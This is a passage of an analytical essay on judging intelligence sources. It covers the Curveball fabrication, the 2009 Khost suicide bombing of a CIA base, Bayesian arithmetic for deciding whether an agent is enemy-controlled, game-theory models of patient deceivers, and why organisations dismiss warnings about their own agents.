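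His question about the notice is fair, since a notice would have been much harder to overlook than a remark in a corridor. Drumheller's account also has less support than it seems to. The group chief and James Pavitt, the head of the clandestine service, both recalled the warning to McLaughlin, but they knew of it only from Drumheller. Still, the group chief heard of the warning shortly afterwards, before anyone knew that Curveball's story was false, so Drumheller is unlikely to have invented it later to protect himself.

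McLaughlin's office also had some of the doubts in writing. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany told headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. Drumheller's division then sent McLaughlin's assistant an email saying that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". But it advised concealing where the information came from if the government used it, and did not call Curveball a fabricator or ask anyone to take his claims out of the speech.

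The commission concluded that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but that officers had softened them when writing them down and passing them up the hierarchy. That is the most likely explanation, and it doesn't require either man to be lying. The commission found no evidence that anyone had warned Powell.

### From Powell's speech to the confession

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that an eyewitness had been at the site when 12 technicians died, and he showed drawings of the trucks. Three days later UN inspectors visited Djerf al Nadaf and took samples, which contained no trace of germ weapons. The building had no doors where Curveball had described them, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of it.

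The visit lasted three and a half hours. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November, so the United States could have pressed for the visit before the speech. The United States ignored the result, and the invasion began in March.

In the spring of 2003, American and allied forces found two trailers that had been built to make hydrogen but that the CIA took for mobile germ factories. Officials sent photographs to Germany, and Curveball said that some components resembled those he had worked on. He could easily have guessed which answer his questioners wanted. They would have learned more if they had mixed the photographs with pictures of unrelated equipment.

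Investigators in Baghdad finally checked whether Curveball could have known what he reported. His personnel file showed that he had been a low-level trainee and had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. The men he had named as its designers had never heard of him. His family said he had been abroad during the supposed 1998 accident, and travel records later confirmed it. By the end of October 2003, the investigation's analysts had reported that his story was "all false". Managers at headquarters would not yet accept this, partly because they still hoped to question him.

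The BND agreed to an interview in March 2004. A CIA officer fluent in German spent more than a week going through the contradictions with Curveball, using satellite pictures. Curveball mumbled, suggested that a picture was doctored, and eventually stopped answering. In May the CIA announced that he appeared to be a fabricator who had "lost his claimed access in 1995". The agency took more than a month to trace and recall the reports based on his information.

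The CIA investigated whether the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed Curveball and found no evidence of it. It thought he had lied to get asylum. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up the story, and said he had done it to bring down Saddam Hussein. The CIA's explanation fits his behaviour better, since he stopped being helpful once Germany let him stay, two years before the invasion of Iraq.

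## Deciding to meet an unproven source: Khost, 2009

Curveball's story fell apart once a CIA officer could question him face to face, but a meeting also brings a hostile agent within reach of the handler's staff. In December 2009 Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, came to the CIA base at Khost in eastern Afghanistan intending to kill the officers who had invited him. They had invited him partly because no American had ever met him.

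### From a Jordanian prison to Waziristan

Al-Balawi treated poor patients in a refugee camp in Jordan and wrote propaganda for al-Qaeda online under a false name. According to Brookings' *The remarkable case of the triple agent and the bombing in Khost* (2019), American intelligence reportedly identified him for Jordan's General Intelligence Department, which arrested him in January 2009. Captain Ali bin Zeid, a cousin of the king, led the arrest and became his handler.

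Al-Balawi gave his interrogators names within three days, and they concluded that they controlled him. After his release, bin Zeid took him to restaurants, bought him groceries and offered him large sums for information on al-Qaeda's leaders. Accounts differ on who suggested that he go to Pakistan. Joby Warrick, a Washington Post reporter who wrote a book on the case, said in Texas Public Radio's *The Al-Qaida 'Triple Agent' Who Infiltrated The CIA* (2011) that al-Balawi offered to go. Al-Balawi said that bin Zeid proposed it, and that he himself could hardly believe his luck because he had been trying to join the jihad for years.

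Al-Balawi gave his version in an interview with al-Qaeda's media arm shortly before his death, available in English as Long War Journal's *Transcript of interview with Jordanian suicide bomber Khurasani* (2010). The interview is propaganda, and he had good reason to claim that he had fooled the Jordanians from the start. He said he had pretended to be afraid of dying and had asked about rewards so that bin Zeid would think he cared only about money. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that Middle Eastern counterterrorism officials also said his allegiance had never wavered. But Friedman, in *Taliban 1, CIA 0*, a commentary written soon after the attack, thought al-Balawi might have cooperated at first and changed his mind in Pakistan, in which case even a perfect test in Jordan would have missed the danger.

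The CIA approved al-Balawi's journey but expected little from it. Warrick said the agency would have lost "almost nothing" if al-Qaeda had killed him. Stephen Garber, who reviewed Warrick's *The Triple Agent* for the CIA's journal, lists warning signs in al-Balawi's past. He had tried to join the insurgency in Iraq, attended meetings of a radical group in Turkey, and named a daughter after a Palestinian hijacker. Garber complains that Warrick never explains why bin Zeid thought such a man worth recruiting. One likely reason is that al-Qaeda would welcome a propagandist it admired, though his record was also the best reason to doubt his loyalty.

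### What he sent, and what it proved

Al-Balawi reached Pakistan in March 2009 and broke off contact for four months. He said that he and the militants planned the silence so that the Jordanians would be relieved to hear from him and readily believe his excuses. After the silence, he sent a video of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a close aide of Osama bin Laden.

The CIA tested him by asking for drone targets. According to Warrick, he instead sent detailed descriptions of the damage from drone strikes, and the officers were pleased that he followed directions and reported from the ground. In November he wrote that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His account of Zawahiri's health matched the CIA's records.

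The CIA was probably right about al-Balawi's access to al-Qaeda. Its director, Leon Panetta, said in 2010 that the agency still believed al-Balawi had been in contact with Zawahiri, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents*. But, as with Zhomov, this access did not prove he was loyal to the CIA, since a true member of al-Qaeda would have had it too.

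The militants also lost little by feeding the CIA the reports that it confirmed. The Americans had fired the missiles themselves, so a description of the damage gave away little. The militants had filmed the video themselves to pass to the CIA. The CIA could check Zawahiri's medical history only because it already had that information. Al-Balawi said that he had mixed invented coordinates with accurate information "which we thought the enemy probably already had knowledge of".

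The request for targets was a much better test, because al-Qaeda could have lost a leader if al-Balawi had answered correctly and in time. In both Warrick's account and his own, he gave no such answer. A genuine agent might have failed too, since hunted men don't tell their guests where they will sleep. Still, this failure was better evidence about his loyalty than all the details the CIA had confirmed.

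### The argument over the place

Al-Balawi said the militants first planned to seize or kill bin Zeid in Peshawar but decided it was too dangerous. In December he begged bin Zeid to come to Miranshah, a town in Pakistan's tribal area, and then suggested the border crossing at Ghulam Khan. Bin Zeid insisted on Khost, which al-Balawi could reach and leave quickly and where the Taliban were unlikely to see them together.

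Al-Balawi could not hope to ambush or kidnap anyone on an American base, so he would have to carry a bomb and die with his victims. Warrick infers that al-Balawi did not want to do this, because he tried to avoid Khost and wrote notes in which he worried about losing his nerve. But in the al-Qaeda interview al-Balawi called the mission a blessing. On 28 December he told bin Zeid that he would come.

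The CIA was right to refuse to meet al-Balawi in Miranshah. But his agreement to come to Khost may have made him look safer than he was, because he had apparently given in to the agency's terms. The base's walls could keep out gunmen, but they could not protect anyone from a bomb under his clothes unless somebody searched him.

### How the CIA prepared to receive him

CIA officers normally meet a source at a discreet site away from their own offices, according to Friedman. The Taliban were strong throughout Khost province, so few such sites were safe, and meeting at the base was defensible.

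Afghan guards normally searched visitors at the outer gate, and American soldiers searched them again farther in. The CIA waived both searches because somebody might recognise al-Balawi and betray him. Jennifer Matthews, the base chief, planned to have him searched at the meeting building, inside the CIA's compound. Some of her security men objected to the plan, according to the extract from Warrick's book in Newsday. Warrick told PBS NewsHour that the CIA often searches informants as soon as they get into the car.

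Protecting the source's identity was a good reason to keep him away from the Afghan guards, but not to postpone the search. Two of the CIA's own guards could have met the car at an empty spot and searched him there. They would have been in great danger, but nobody else would have been near him.

Headquarters had advised Matthews to treat the source as a distinguished guest, and the base had a birthday cake ready for him. Fourteen people waited outside to greet him. Some had jobs to do later, such as questioning him, checking his health and fitting him with tracking equipment, but none of these had to start before he was searched.

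Bin Zeid was the only person waiting at Khost who knew al-Balawi. His CIA counterpart in Jordan, Darren LaBonte, thought too many people were involved, the case was moving too fast, and al-Balawi was dictating the terms. Newsday's reviewer writes that bin Zeid had doubts too, while Brookings says he prevailed over doubters in his own service. Both may be true, since a handler with doubts has good reason to want a meeting. Matthews was an expert on al-Qaeda, but she had been in Afghanistan for only three months and had never run an informant.

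One purpose of the meeting was to find out whether al-Balawi was telling the truth, but the arrangements for his arrival made sense only if the CIA already knew he was truthful.

### The bombing

On 30 December an Afghan driver picked al-Balawi up at Ghulam Khan. On the way al-Balawi phoned bin Zeid, repeated his worry that the Afghan guards might be spies, and asked to be treated like a friend. The car passed three checkpoints without being searched and stopped in front of the meeting building.

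When an American guard opened the door, al-Balawi slid away from him across the seat and got out on the other side with one hand hidden. Two security contractors, Jeremy Wise and Dane Paresi, ordered him to show his hands, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Bernhardt et al v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Al-Balawi then set off a vest containing more than 30 pounds of explosives and shrapnel.

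The explosion killed al-Balawi and nine others: five CIA employees, the two contractors, bin Zeid and the driver. Matthews and LaBonte were among the dead. The CIA's *Remembering Khowst* also names Harold Brown, Elizabeth Hanson and Scott Roberson. Six other CIA officers were wounded. Panetta said the toll could have been higher if the car had not stood between the bomber and most of the Americans. The CIA had not lost so many people in a day since the 1983 bombing of the US embassy in Beirut.

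The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The CIA, a dirty bomb plot and drones* (2011) reports that the Pakistani Taliban, the allied Haqqani network and al-Qaeda all claimed a part in the attack. Journalists often call al-Balawi a triple agent because he seemed to go from al-Qaeda to Jordan and back, but "double agent" is accurate enough.

### The warning from Jordan

Twenty-five days before the bombing, another Jordanian intelligence officer told a CIA officer in Amman that al-Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda and luring the Americans into a trap. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan*, the Jordanian was suspicious because al-Balawi kept asking for a meeting in Miranshah. The Jordanian offered no specific evidence.

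The CIA officer told neither headquarters nor Khost. He suspected that the Jordanian was jealous of bin Zeid and wanted to wreck the operation, according to a New York Times report carried by NDTV. Panetta later called the officer's decision wrong but reasonable, because the suspicions were not clear enough.

This is too generous, because a jealous colleague can be right, and the CIA could have checked his point about Miranshah in al-Balawi's own messages. The officer could also have passed on the warning along with his doubts about the man who gave it. The warning might not have stopped the meeting, since anyone who feared an ambush in Pakistan could have thought that meeting at Khost removed the danger. But it would have strengthened the case for an earlier search.

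About three weeks before the attack, some people inside the CIA had their own suspicions about the source. An intelligence official told Fox News that the agency weighed these against the intelligence it had confirmed. That intelligence should not have offset the suspicions, because they concerned his loyalty.

### The CIA's review

Panetta announced the results of an internal review on 19 October 2010, in a message to staff that appears in full in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing*. The review concluded that al-Balawi "was not fully vetted" and that security precautions had been insufficient. Two outsiders, the former ambassador Thomas Pickering and the former CIA official Charles Allen, had examined the case separately and agreed.

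The CIA had never formally vetted Humam al-Balawi for counterintelligence risks. Garber, citing Warrick's book, gives three reasons: the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were keeping the agency busy, an allied service had recruited him, and senior policymakers were eager for a blow against al-Qaeda. The CIA's reliance on an allied service resembles the American reliance on German intelligence in the Curveball case. The Jordanians had at least met al-Balawi many times, but the CIA still needed an assessment of him that was independent of bin Zeid's.

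Panetta also told reporters that so many parts of the CIA had joined the operation that nobody seemed to know who was in charge. Some officers had used email and instant messages instead of official cables, so important information did not reach everyone who needed it.

He accepted all 23 of the review's recommendations. They included creating a board of senior officers to examine staffing, training and security in war zones, a group of veterans to help with the most critical operations, and a counterintelligence cell to vet the riskiest and most promising sources. They also included searching everyone who entered a CIA base.

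### Who was responsible

The review held no individual or group responsible. Panetta said the failures were systemic, though it would have been easier to blame one person and return to business as usual. Current and former officials told the New York Times that another reason was that some of those who may have been at fault had died in the explosion. They were especially careful about how much blame to assign to Matthews.

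Charles Faddis, a retired CIA case officer, called the mistakes "gross negligence". He said he had met potential agents in hostile places hundreds of times and would never have failed to search one, let alone brought him close to a group of colleagues. The guards could have searched al-Balawi in the car. Faddis also thought the agency had spared individuals because so many people shared the fault that it would have had to punish them all.

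Panetta had rejected such criticism in a newspaper article eleven days after the attack, comparing talk of "poor tradecraft" to saying that Marines who die in a firefight brought it on themselves by fighting badly. ABC News' *As Victims Are Mourned, Panetta Says CIA Was About to Search Attacker* reports his statement that security officers were about to search the attacker at a distance from the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA director defends agency after Afghanistan suicide blast* quotes him as writing that "no one ignored the hazards". In October he stood by the comparison with the Marines but admitted a series of breakdowns.

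Faddis makes the stronger argument about the search. The guards intended to search al-Balawi, but the number of dead shows that they had not kept him far enough from everyone else, and the CIA's own review found the precautions insufficient.

Individual blame is harder to assign. Robert Baer, another former CIA officer, argued that the agency had let its operational skills decline and had set Matthews up to fail, according to emptywheel's *CIA Had Warning on Khost Attack, Will Not Hold Anyone Responsible*. It would have been unfair to blame her alone, because headquarters had helped decide on the meeting and advised her on how to treat the guest. Headquarters' involvement is also a reason to ask who gave an inexperienced officer this job, a question Panetta left unanswered when he spoke of systemic failure.

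As a partial excuse, Warrick says that no agent had ever tried to blow himself up among CIA officers, so nobody expected it. But the danger was not entirely new. In August 2009 a militant who pretended to be surrendering had set off a bomb beside the Saudi counterterrorism chief, Muhammad bin Nayef, an attack al-Balawi mentioned in his interview. Two of al-Qaeda's allies had also run double agents in Afghanistan during the previous year, according to a column by David Ignatius excerpted in Small Wars Journal.

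The CIA could have searched al-Balawi before he came near the others without foreseeing a suicide bombing or deciding whether he was loyal. If he had been genuine, an early search by American guards would have delayed him a few minutes and perhaps offended him.

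## How much a passed or failed test should change the handler's mind

Most decisions about a distant agent depend on whether the enemy controls him. Headquarters should judge how likely that is before it parachutes a colleague to him or moves a division because of his reports. Hardly any test can settle the question, so the handler has to work out how much each result should change that estimate.

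The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If there is a 20% chance that an agent has been captured and an 80% chance that he is free, the odds of capture are 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives, the handler estimates how often a captured agent would produce it and how often a free one would. He divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplies his old odds by it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

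*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes research at the agency on using the theorem to warn of war. Analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds of war. If foreign troops were twice as likely to move to a border when war was coming as when it wasn't, the ratio was 2. Supporters liked the method because people seem to be better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them. Critics objected that no two analysts would choose the same number. Supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

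All the figures in the examples below are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates for any real service.

### One missing check, then another

Suppose the enemy holds one in five of a service's radio operators. Captured operators leave the security check out of 80% of their messages, and free operators forget it in 10%. A message without the check is then 8 times as likely to come from a captured operator as from a free one, a likelihood ratio of 8. Receiving one raises the odds that its sender has been captured from 1:4 to 8:4, or from a 20% chance to 67%.

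Counting operators gives the same answer. Of 100 operators, 20 are prisoners and 80 are free. Sixteen of the prisoners and eight of the free operators omit the check, so 16 of the 24 messages without it come from prisoners.

An officer who says his operators are always forgetting their checks is disputing the estimate that free operators omit them 10% of the time. If the true figure were 40%, captured operators would be only twice as likely as free ones to omit a check, and one omission would raise the chance of capture to 33%. This argument is the reasonable part of the British defence of SOE's Dutch section.

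A second omission multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%, but only if a free operator who forgets the check once is no more likely to forget it the next time. Suppose instead that 10% of free operators always forget it and the others never do, while 80% of prisoners always withhold it. Then all 24 men who left it out of the first message will leave it out of the second. Sixteen of them are prisoners, so the chance that an operator who omits the check is a prisoner stays at 67% however many messages arrive.

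Zlotnick met the same difficulty in warnings of invasion. "No invasion" can mean that a large country is leaving its neighbour alone or that it is bullying the neighbour without attacking. After weeks of threats, only the second is believable. A country that only wanted to bully its neighbour would also move troops to the border, so the analyst learns almost nothing new from the movement. Similarly, the hypothesis that an operator is free covers both careful and careless operators, but after one omission mainly the careless ones remain plausible.

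The operator's earlier messages can settle which kind he is, as Lauwers's 17 correct checks should have done.

A correct check lowers the chance of capture from 20% to about 5%, because prisoners include it 20% of the time and free men 90%. Zlotnick pointed out that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time because governments change their minds. A correct check loses value too, since an operator can be arrested even more suddenly. If the police arrest 10% of free operators each month, the 5% becomes about 15% a month later, even without a suspicious message.

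### What a run of true reports proves

A handler can also compare an agent's reports with events. Suppose that 90% of a free agent's reports prove true, with the rest being honest mistakes, compared with 70% of a doubled agent's. Each true report has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 90, or about 0.78. Five in a row multiply the odds that the agent is doubled by about 0.28, which lowers a 20% probability to about 7%.

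One false report has a likelihood ratio of 30 to 10, so it triples the odds that the agent isn't genuine and reverses most of the drop from the five true reports.

But the opposing service chooses how accurate its agent's reports are, so it can change the 70%. If it raises his accuracy to 90%, the same as an honest agent's, every ratio becomes 1, and five or even fifty true reports leave suspicion at 20%. If it raises his accuracy to 95%, he is right more often than an honest agent, and five true reports should raise suspicion slightly, to about 25%, though few handlers would suspect an agent more for being right.

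The handler can also err by counting the same belief twice. Zlotnick noticed that analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba also doubted the refugees who said they had seen them. Some of that doubt is legitimate, since an unlikely claim needs better evidence. But a handler who dismisses a warning because he trusts the agent can't then count the lack of credible warnings as another reason to trust him.

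### Five agents or one voice

Suppose five agents all report that an army is gathering in the south-east. The handler starts at even odds, and each agent is three times as likely to send this report if it is true as if it is false. If the agents are independent, he multiplies the odds by 3 for each report and reaches 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If all five are repeating one source, they count as a single report, and the odds should rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

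The handler will rarely know whether the enemy controls all his agents, and even a small chance of this matters a great deal. Suppose an honest agent would report the army 60% of the time if it were there and 20% of the time if it were not, which keeps the ratio at 3. Five honest agents would then all report it only about 8% of the time even if it were there, because usually at least one would miss it. An enemy who ran all five and wanted the handler to believe in the army would have them all report it every time, whether or not it existed.

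Perfect agreement is therefore a sign that the enemy controls the agents. If the handler began with a 1% suspicion that one enemy ran all five, their agreement should make him about 89% confident in their report, not 99.6%. If he began with a 10% suspicion, he should be only about 63% confident, less than if he had heard it from one agent he knew to be honest. Adding more agents of the same kind would hardly help. A better check would be one source that the enemy could not have reached, such as an aerial photograph of a place the agents had not mentioned.

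### When to stop sending people

Headquarters can stop sending people to an operator before it is certain that he is a prisoner. It needs to compare what it would lose by stopping with what it would gain.

Call the gain from landing an agent safely 1, and suppose that losing one costs 9. If the chance that the enemy holds the operator is p, a drop brings in 1 with probability 1 − p and costs 9 with probability p. On average it is worth:

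(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is positive only while p is below 10%, so headquarters should stop once the odds of capture exceed the ratio of gain to loss, here 1 to 9.

With one operator in five under enemy control, the risk is already over the limit for a drop before headquarters reads a message. A correct check lowers the risk to about 5%, which allows a drop, but a month later it is back above 10% and headquarters needs another check. After one missing check, the risk is 67%, and a drop would make sense only if the harm from losing an agent were less than half the benefit of landing one. For the officer with the forgetful operators, the risk is 33%, which is still more than three times the limit, so he would be wrong to send anyone even though his man is probably free.

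The limit depends on what headquarters is sending. If losing a container of weapons does about as much harm as delivering it does good, the limit for containers is 50%. The limit also depends on the alternatives. If the agent could land safely somewhere else and achieve half as much, only the other half justifies the risk, and the limit falls to 5%. An officer who counts only the loss of the agent will set the limit too high, because a capture also gives the enemy codes, equipment and the names of other people to arrest.

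### Sobel's patient enemy

The example of the true reports assumed that a controlled agent lies at a steady rate, but a capable enemy would save his lies. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) modelled a receiver who must repeatedly rely on messages from a sender whose motives he doesn't know. The sender is either a friend, who wants the receiver to decide well, or an enemy, who wants him to decide badly. After each decision the receiver learns whether the message was true. The friend always tells the truth, so one lie exposes the enemy, and the receiver stops listening.

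The enemy can therefore use his credibility only once. Suppose he will send five reports. A lie would gain him 1 point in any of the first four and 20 in the fifth, and he loses 1 point with each true report because it helps his opponent. If he lies at once, he gains 1 point, but if he tells the truth four times and then lies, he gains 20 and loses 4, for a net gain of 16. He will therefore wait, as MI5 did with Garbo until the Allies were ashore in Normandy.

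A receiver who understands this will be wary of the fifth report, so the enemy gains less by waiting until then to lie. He may lie earlier instead, and he does best if the receiver can't predict when. As Morris (1997) summarises the result, the bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) analyses a related game adapted from David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post five times, each time choosing between a dull candidate worth 0.5 and an able one who is worth 1 if he behaves well and nothing if he doesn't. The board thinks there is only a one in three chance that the able man is well disposed, so if it were choosing just once, it would take the dull one.

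Over five rounds the board chooses the able man at least four times, because even if he is hostile he wants to keep the post. The hostile type behaves perfectly for three rounds, misbehaves half the time in the fourth, and always misbehaves in the fifth. The board benefits from his good behaviour in the first three rounds but learns nothing about whether he is hostile, since both types act alike. Its confidence that he is not hostile stays at one in three, and rises to one in two only if he behaves well in the fourth round.

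A handler can therefore use reports from someone he thinks is probably an enemy, as long as he doesn't treat their usefulness as proof that the agent is loyal. He should ask how much an enemy would gain from each report if it were false. When an enemy would gain a great deal, the agent's good record is least reliable as a guide, and the report needs confirmation from other sources.

Starting with small stakes is only a partial remedy, because it limits the damage from an impatient enemy but a patient one can behave well until the stakes are high. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a game in which the person receiving the advice has the hidden motives. If the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best when the stakes begin small and grow. In one example, the game lasts ten rounds and the receiver initially has a 90% chance of being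 biased. A biased receiver behaves well for the first six rounds, so the sender learns nothing from them. Even after nine good rounds, the chance of bias is still 50%, and the last round carries about three-quarters of the total stakes.

An enemy can also build trust by not acting on what he knows. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) modelled a spy who delays using his information to appear ignorant, so that his target acts more openly. Buckmaster overlooked this possibility when he defended Déricourt. Trust may even backfire with a wavering agent. In *Trusting a Double Agent*, Grant (2021) found that greater trust from one of two rival services inclines the agent to side against it, because he can gain an advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts him.

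A real enemy may be able to lie several times, not just once as in Sobel's model, because handlers often can't tell whether a report was false, or they excuse it, as the Germans did each time a reported invasion of Norway didn't happen. Morris showed that an honest adviser, who always tells the truth in Sobel's model, may also misreport to protect his reputation. A loyal agent who has learned something that sounds like enemy propaganda might keep it to himself so that the handler will believe him next time.

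### Tests that a controller can't pass or won't pay for

A test is informative only if free and controlled agents would produce different results. The table applies illustrative rates to an agent who the handler initially thinks has a 20% chance of being controlled.

| Result | How often from a free agent | How often from a controlled agent | New suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security check missing | 10% | 80% | 67% |
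| Security check present | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Correct answer that captors could get from a prisoner | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| He delivers a secret that would badly hurt the opponent | 30% | 1% | Under 1% |
| He fails to deliver it | 70% | 99% | 26% |

Passing a test tells the handler most when a controlled agent would almost never pass it. The controlling service may lack something it needs to pass, as the Germans lacked the messages that Morel had agreed with departing agents by word of mouth. Or it may be able to pass but decide that doing so would mean giving up too much, as the KGB did when the CIA offered to bring Zhomov out.

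The last two rows show that supplying a valuable secret would nearly clear an agent, but a single failure to supply one proves little, because most genuine agents would fail too. Four failures would raise suspicion to about 50% if each had a separate cause. But an agent who lacks access to such secrets will fail every time for the same innocent reason, so, as with the forgetful radio operator, repeated failures add little evidence. The handler should vary his requests so that one excuse can't cover them all.

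The 1% figure is also less reliable than it looks. An opponent will give up more to pass a test if he expects to gain more from the lie that follows, and a service preparing to mislead an enemy about an invasion can justify giving away a good deal first. The handler seldom knows what that lie will be, so he can't be sure that his test demands a large enough sacrifice. A signal held only in the agent's and handler's memories works regardless of how much the opponent will give up, provided the agent keeps it secret under interrogation.

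## Why organisations overrule warnings about their own agents

An organisation can use Bayes' rule to work out when to stop trusting an agent, but somebody still has to act on the result. In most of these cases, at least one person saw a warning in time to prevent some of the losses.

| Case | Warning | Who saw it | Who could have acted | Why they carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1942 | Lauwers's security check was missing | MI6 signals staff | Blizard, head of SOE's Dutch section | He blamed nerves and poor reception |
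| France, 1943 | Norman's true check was missing | Staff at the receiving station | Buckmaster, head of F Section | He thought Norman would never work under duress |
| Britain, 1940–45 | Tate's whole group looked suspect | Officers in Berlin | The Abwehr's chiefs | Handlers defended their own agents |
| Belarus, 1944 | Scherhorn's messages might be a radio playback | Worgitzky, in one account | Gehlen and the high command | They would not risk abandoning German troops |
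| Cuba, to 1987 | Agents kept failing the polygraph | CIA examiners | The head of Cuban operations | He blamed the tests |
| Moscow, 1987–90 | Zhomov dodged test questions | Counterintelligence officers | Leaders of the Soviet division | Some feared offending him |
| Curveball, 2002–03 | He might be a fabricator | Drumheller and his group chief | McLaughlin | Analysts vouched for him, and the doubts grew milder on their way up |
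| Khost, 2009 | Al-Balawi might be setting a trap | A CIA officer in Amman | That officer, headquarters and the base | The officer suspected jealousy and told neither |

Most of the excuses in the last column were plausible, since operators did forget their checks and colleagues do get jealous. It is harder to explain why so many organisations settled on the innocent explanation and, in several cases, kept to it as warnings accumulated.

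### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine set out truth-default theory in 2014. He argues that people normally don't consider whether someone speaking to them might be lying. This usually serves them well, because most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. They become suspicious only in response to a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party.

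Experiments support the first part of this. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled more than 200 studies and found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, for an average of 54%. Police officers and other professionals did little better than anyone else. When Levine and his colleagues varied the share of honest statements, judges were more accurate when more of the statements were honest, as we would expect if people believe most of what they hear. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had detected the lie from the liar's manner alone.

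People also resist accusations that come from somebody else. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short statements about events such as car accidents. Each came with a verdict, supposedly from lie-detecting software, and participants then gave their own on a 100-point scale. For one group, the software was right 89% of the time. When its verdict was "lie", this group's ratings were on average 17 points closer to the truthful end than the software's, but when its verdict was "truthful", they were only 3 points closer to the lying end. The group would have caught more lies by accepting the software's verdicts.

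Participants in both groups also disagreed more with accusations that were made more confidently. This is partly arithmetic, since an extreme verdict leaves more room for disagreement. But their disagreement with "truthful" verdicts hardly changed however confidently they were given, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

Truth-default theory fits the handlers' early trust in their agents better than it fits their response to warnings. A warning from a third party should have ended that trust, and sometimes it did. F Section assumed for two months that the Germans probably held Noor Inayat Khan, and Gerber and Redmond suspected Zhomov from the start. A general readiness to believe people can't explain why London doubted Dourlein and Ubbink, who had escaped from a German prison and were telling the truth, or why the CIA officer in Amman dismissed an honest Jordanian. In both cases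 the organisation believed a source it already trusted over a newcomer who contradicted him.

### First impressions that outlive their evidence

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, offered an explanation for this preference in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He described an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some participants they had done very well and others they had done badly, regardless of their real scores, and later admitted that the results were made up. Those told they had done well still rated their own ability at the task higher than the others rated theirs.

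Heuer thought that people invent reasons to explain a result and keep believing those reasons after the result is discredited. Someone who decides that he did well at a task because he is a good judge of character still believes he is one after learning that he did not do well. Heuer expected analysts to react the same way when they learn that an opponent controls a source. They may decide that the source's information is valid anyway, or doubt the report that exposed the source.

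CIA managers did something like this when they rejected their own investigators' finding about Curveball. But impressions can change, as Antelme's opinion of Norman did after he read the messages closely. SOE's Dutch section had a harder task than the people in Heuer's experiment, because the Germans kept sending it new evidence that its agents were well.

### Promotions and "the hunger"

Many of the people who judged these agents also stood to lose if the agents were bad. Redmond, the former CIA counterintelligence chief, described officers who refused to believe that their sources were fabricators or under hostile control, "particularly when promotions were involved". Orleans quotes him in Studies in Intelligence and adds a less selfish motive, "the hunger", a case officer's desire for a spectacular success. A former division chief told Orleans that it was not unheard of for officers to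 make the best of a valuable case despite their doubts about the source.

Redmond's job was to find bad cases, so he had a professional reason to see careerism in the officers who defended them. However, the CIA's management came to a similar view. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then the agency's director, promised to reward officers for the quality of the agents they recruited instead of the number. Under the old system, an officer benefited from a recruitment when he made it, but evidence that the agent was bad might appear years later, when someone else was in charge.

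Abwehr officers had similar incentives, because they owed their standing to their agents and sometimes relied on them to avoid being sent to the Russian front. But personal ambition doesn't explain the German rescue of Scherhorn's men well, at least at first, and it can't explain why the officer in Amman, who had not recruited al-Balawi, stayed silent.

An officer can also keep a case going without believing in it. Gerber was still sceptical of Zhomov when he left the Soviet division in 1989. His successor, Milt Bearden, resisted the counterintelligence officers' views but had worries of his own. Ending the case would have meant losing a possibly valuable source immediately, while continuing it seemed to do little harm from one month to the next.

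### Who judges, and who hears the doubts

Blizard, Buckmaster and the head of Cuban operations each ruled on warnings about their own sections' agents. They had approved the earlier decisions to trust those agents, so even if they gave no thought to promotion, accepting a warning would have meant admitting that they had sent people or money to the enemy. The signals staff and polygraph examiners had no such stake, but they could only advise.

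A rival organisation's warning is easy to discount because the rival may gain from giving it. The Jordanian who doubted al-Balawi might really have been jealous of bin Zeid. SOE and MI6 were rivals too, although nobody has shown that Blizard ignored the missing checks for that reason. An opponent can exploit this kind of distrust, as Giskes did when he told London that its two escaped agents were now working for the Gestapo.

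Secrecy can stop people who have doubts from finding one another. Marks said a superior had ordered him not to discuss his suspicions about the Netherlands. The five people at CIA headquarters with access to the Zhomov case mostly asked one another for opinions. This restriction was reasonable because Ames was still in the agency, but a small group that has worked on the same case for years is unlikely to produce a fresh opinion.

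The CIA also hesitated to ask Zhomov hard questions for fear of offending him, which Orleans calls a common worry in sensitive cases. It similarly deferred to Germany when it accepted the BND's limits on access to Curveball. Pressing a source risks losing him if he is genuine, but a service that avoids testing him for that reason is assuming he is genuine before it knows.

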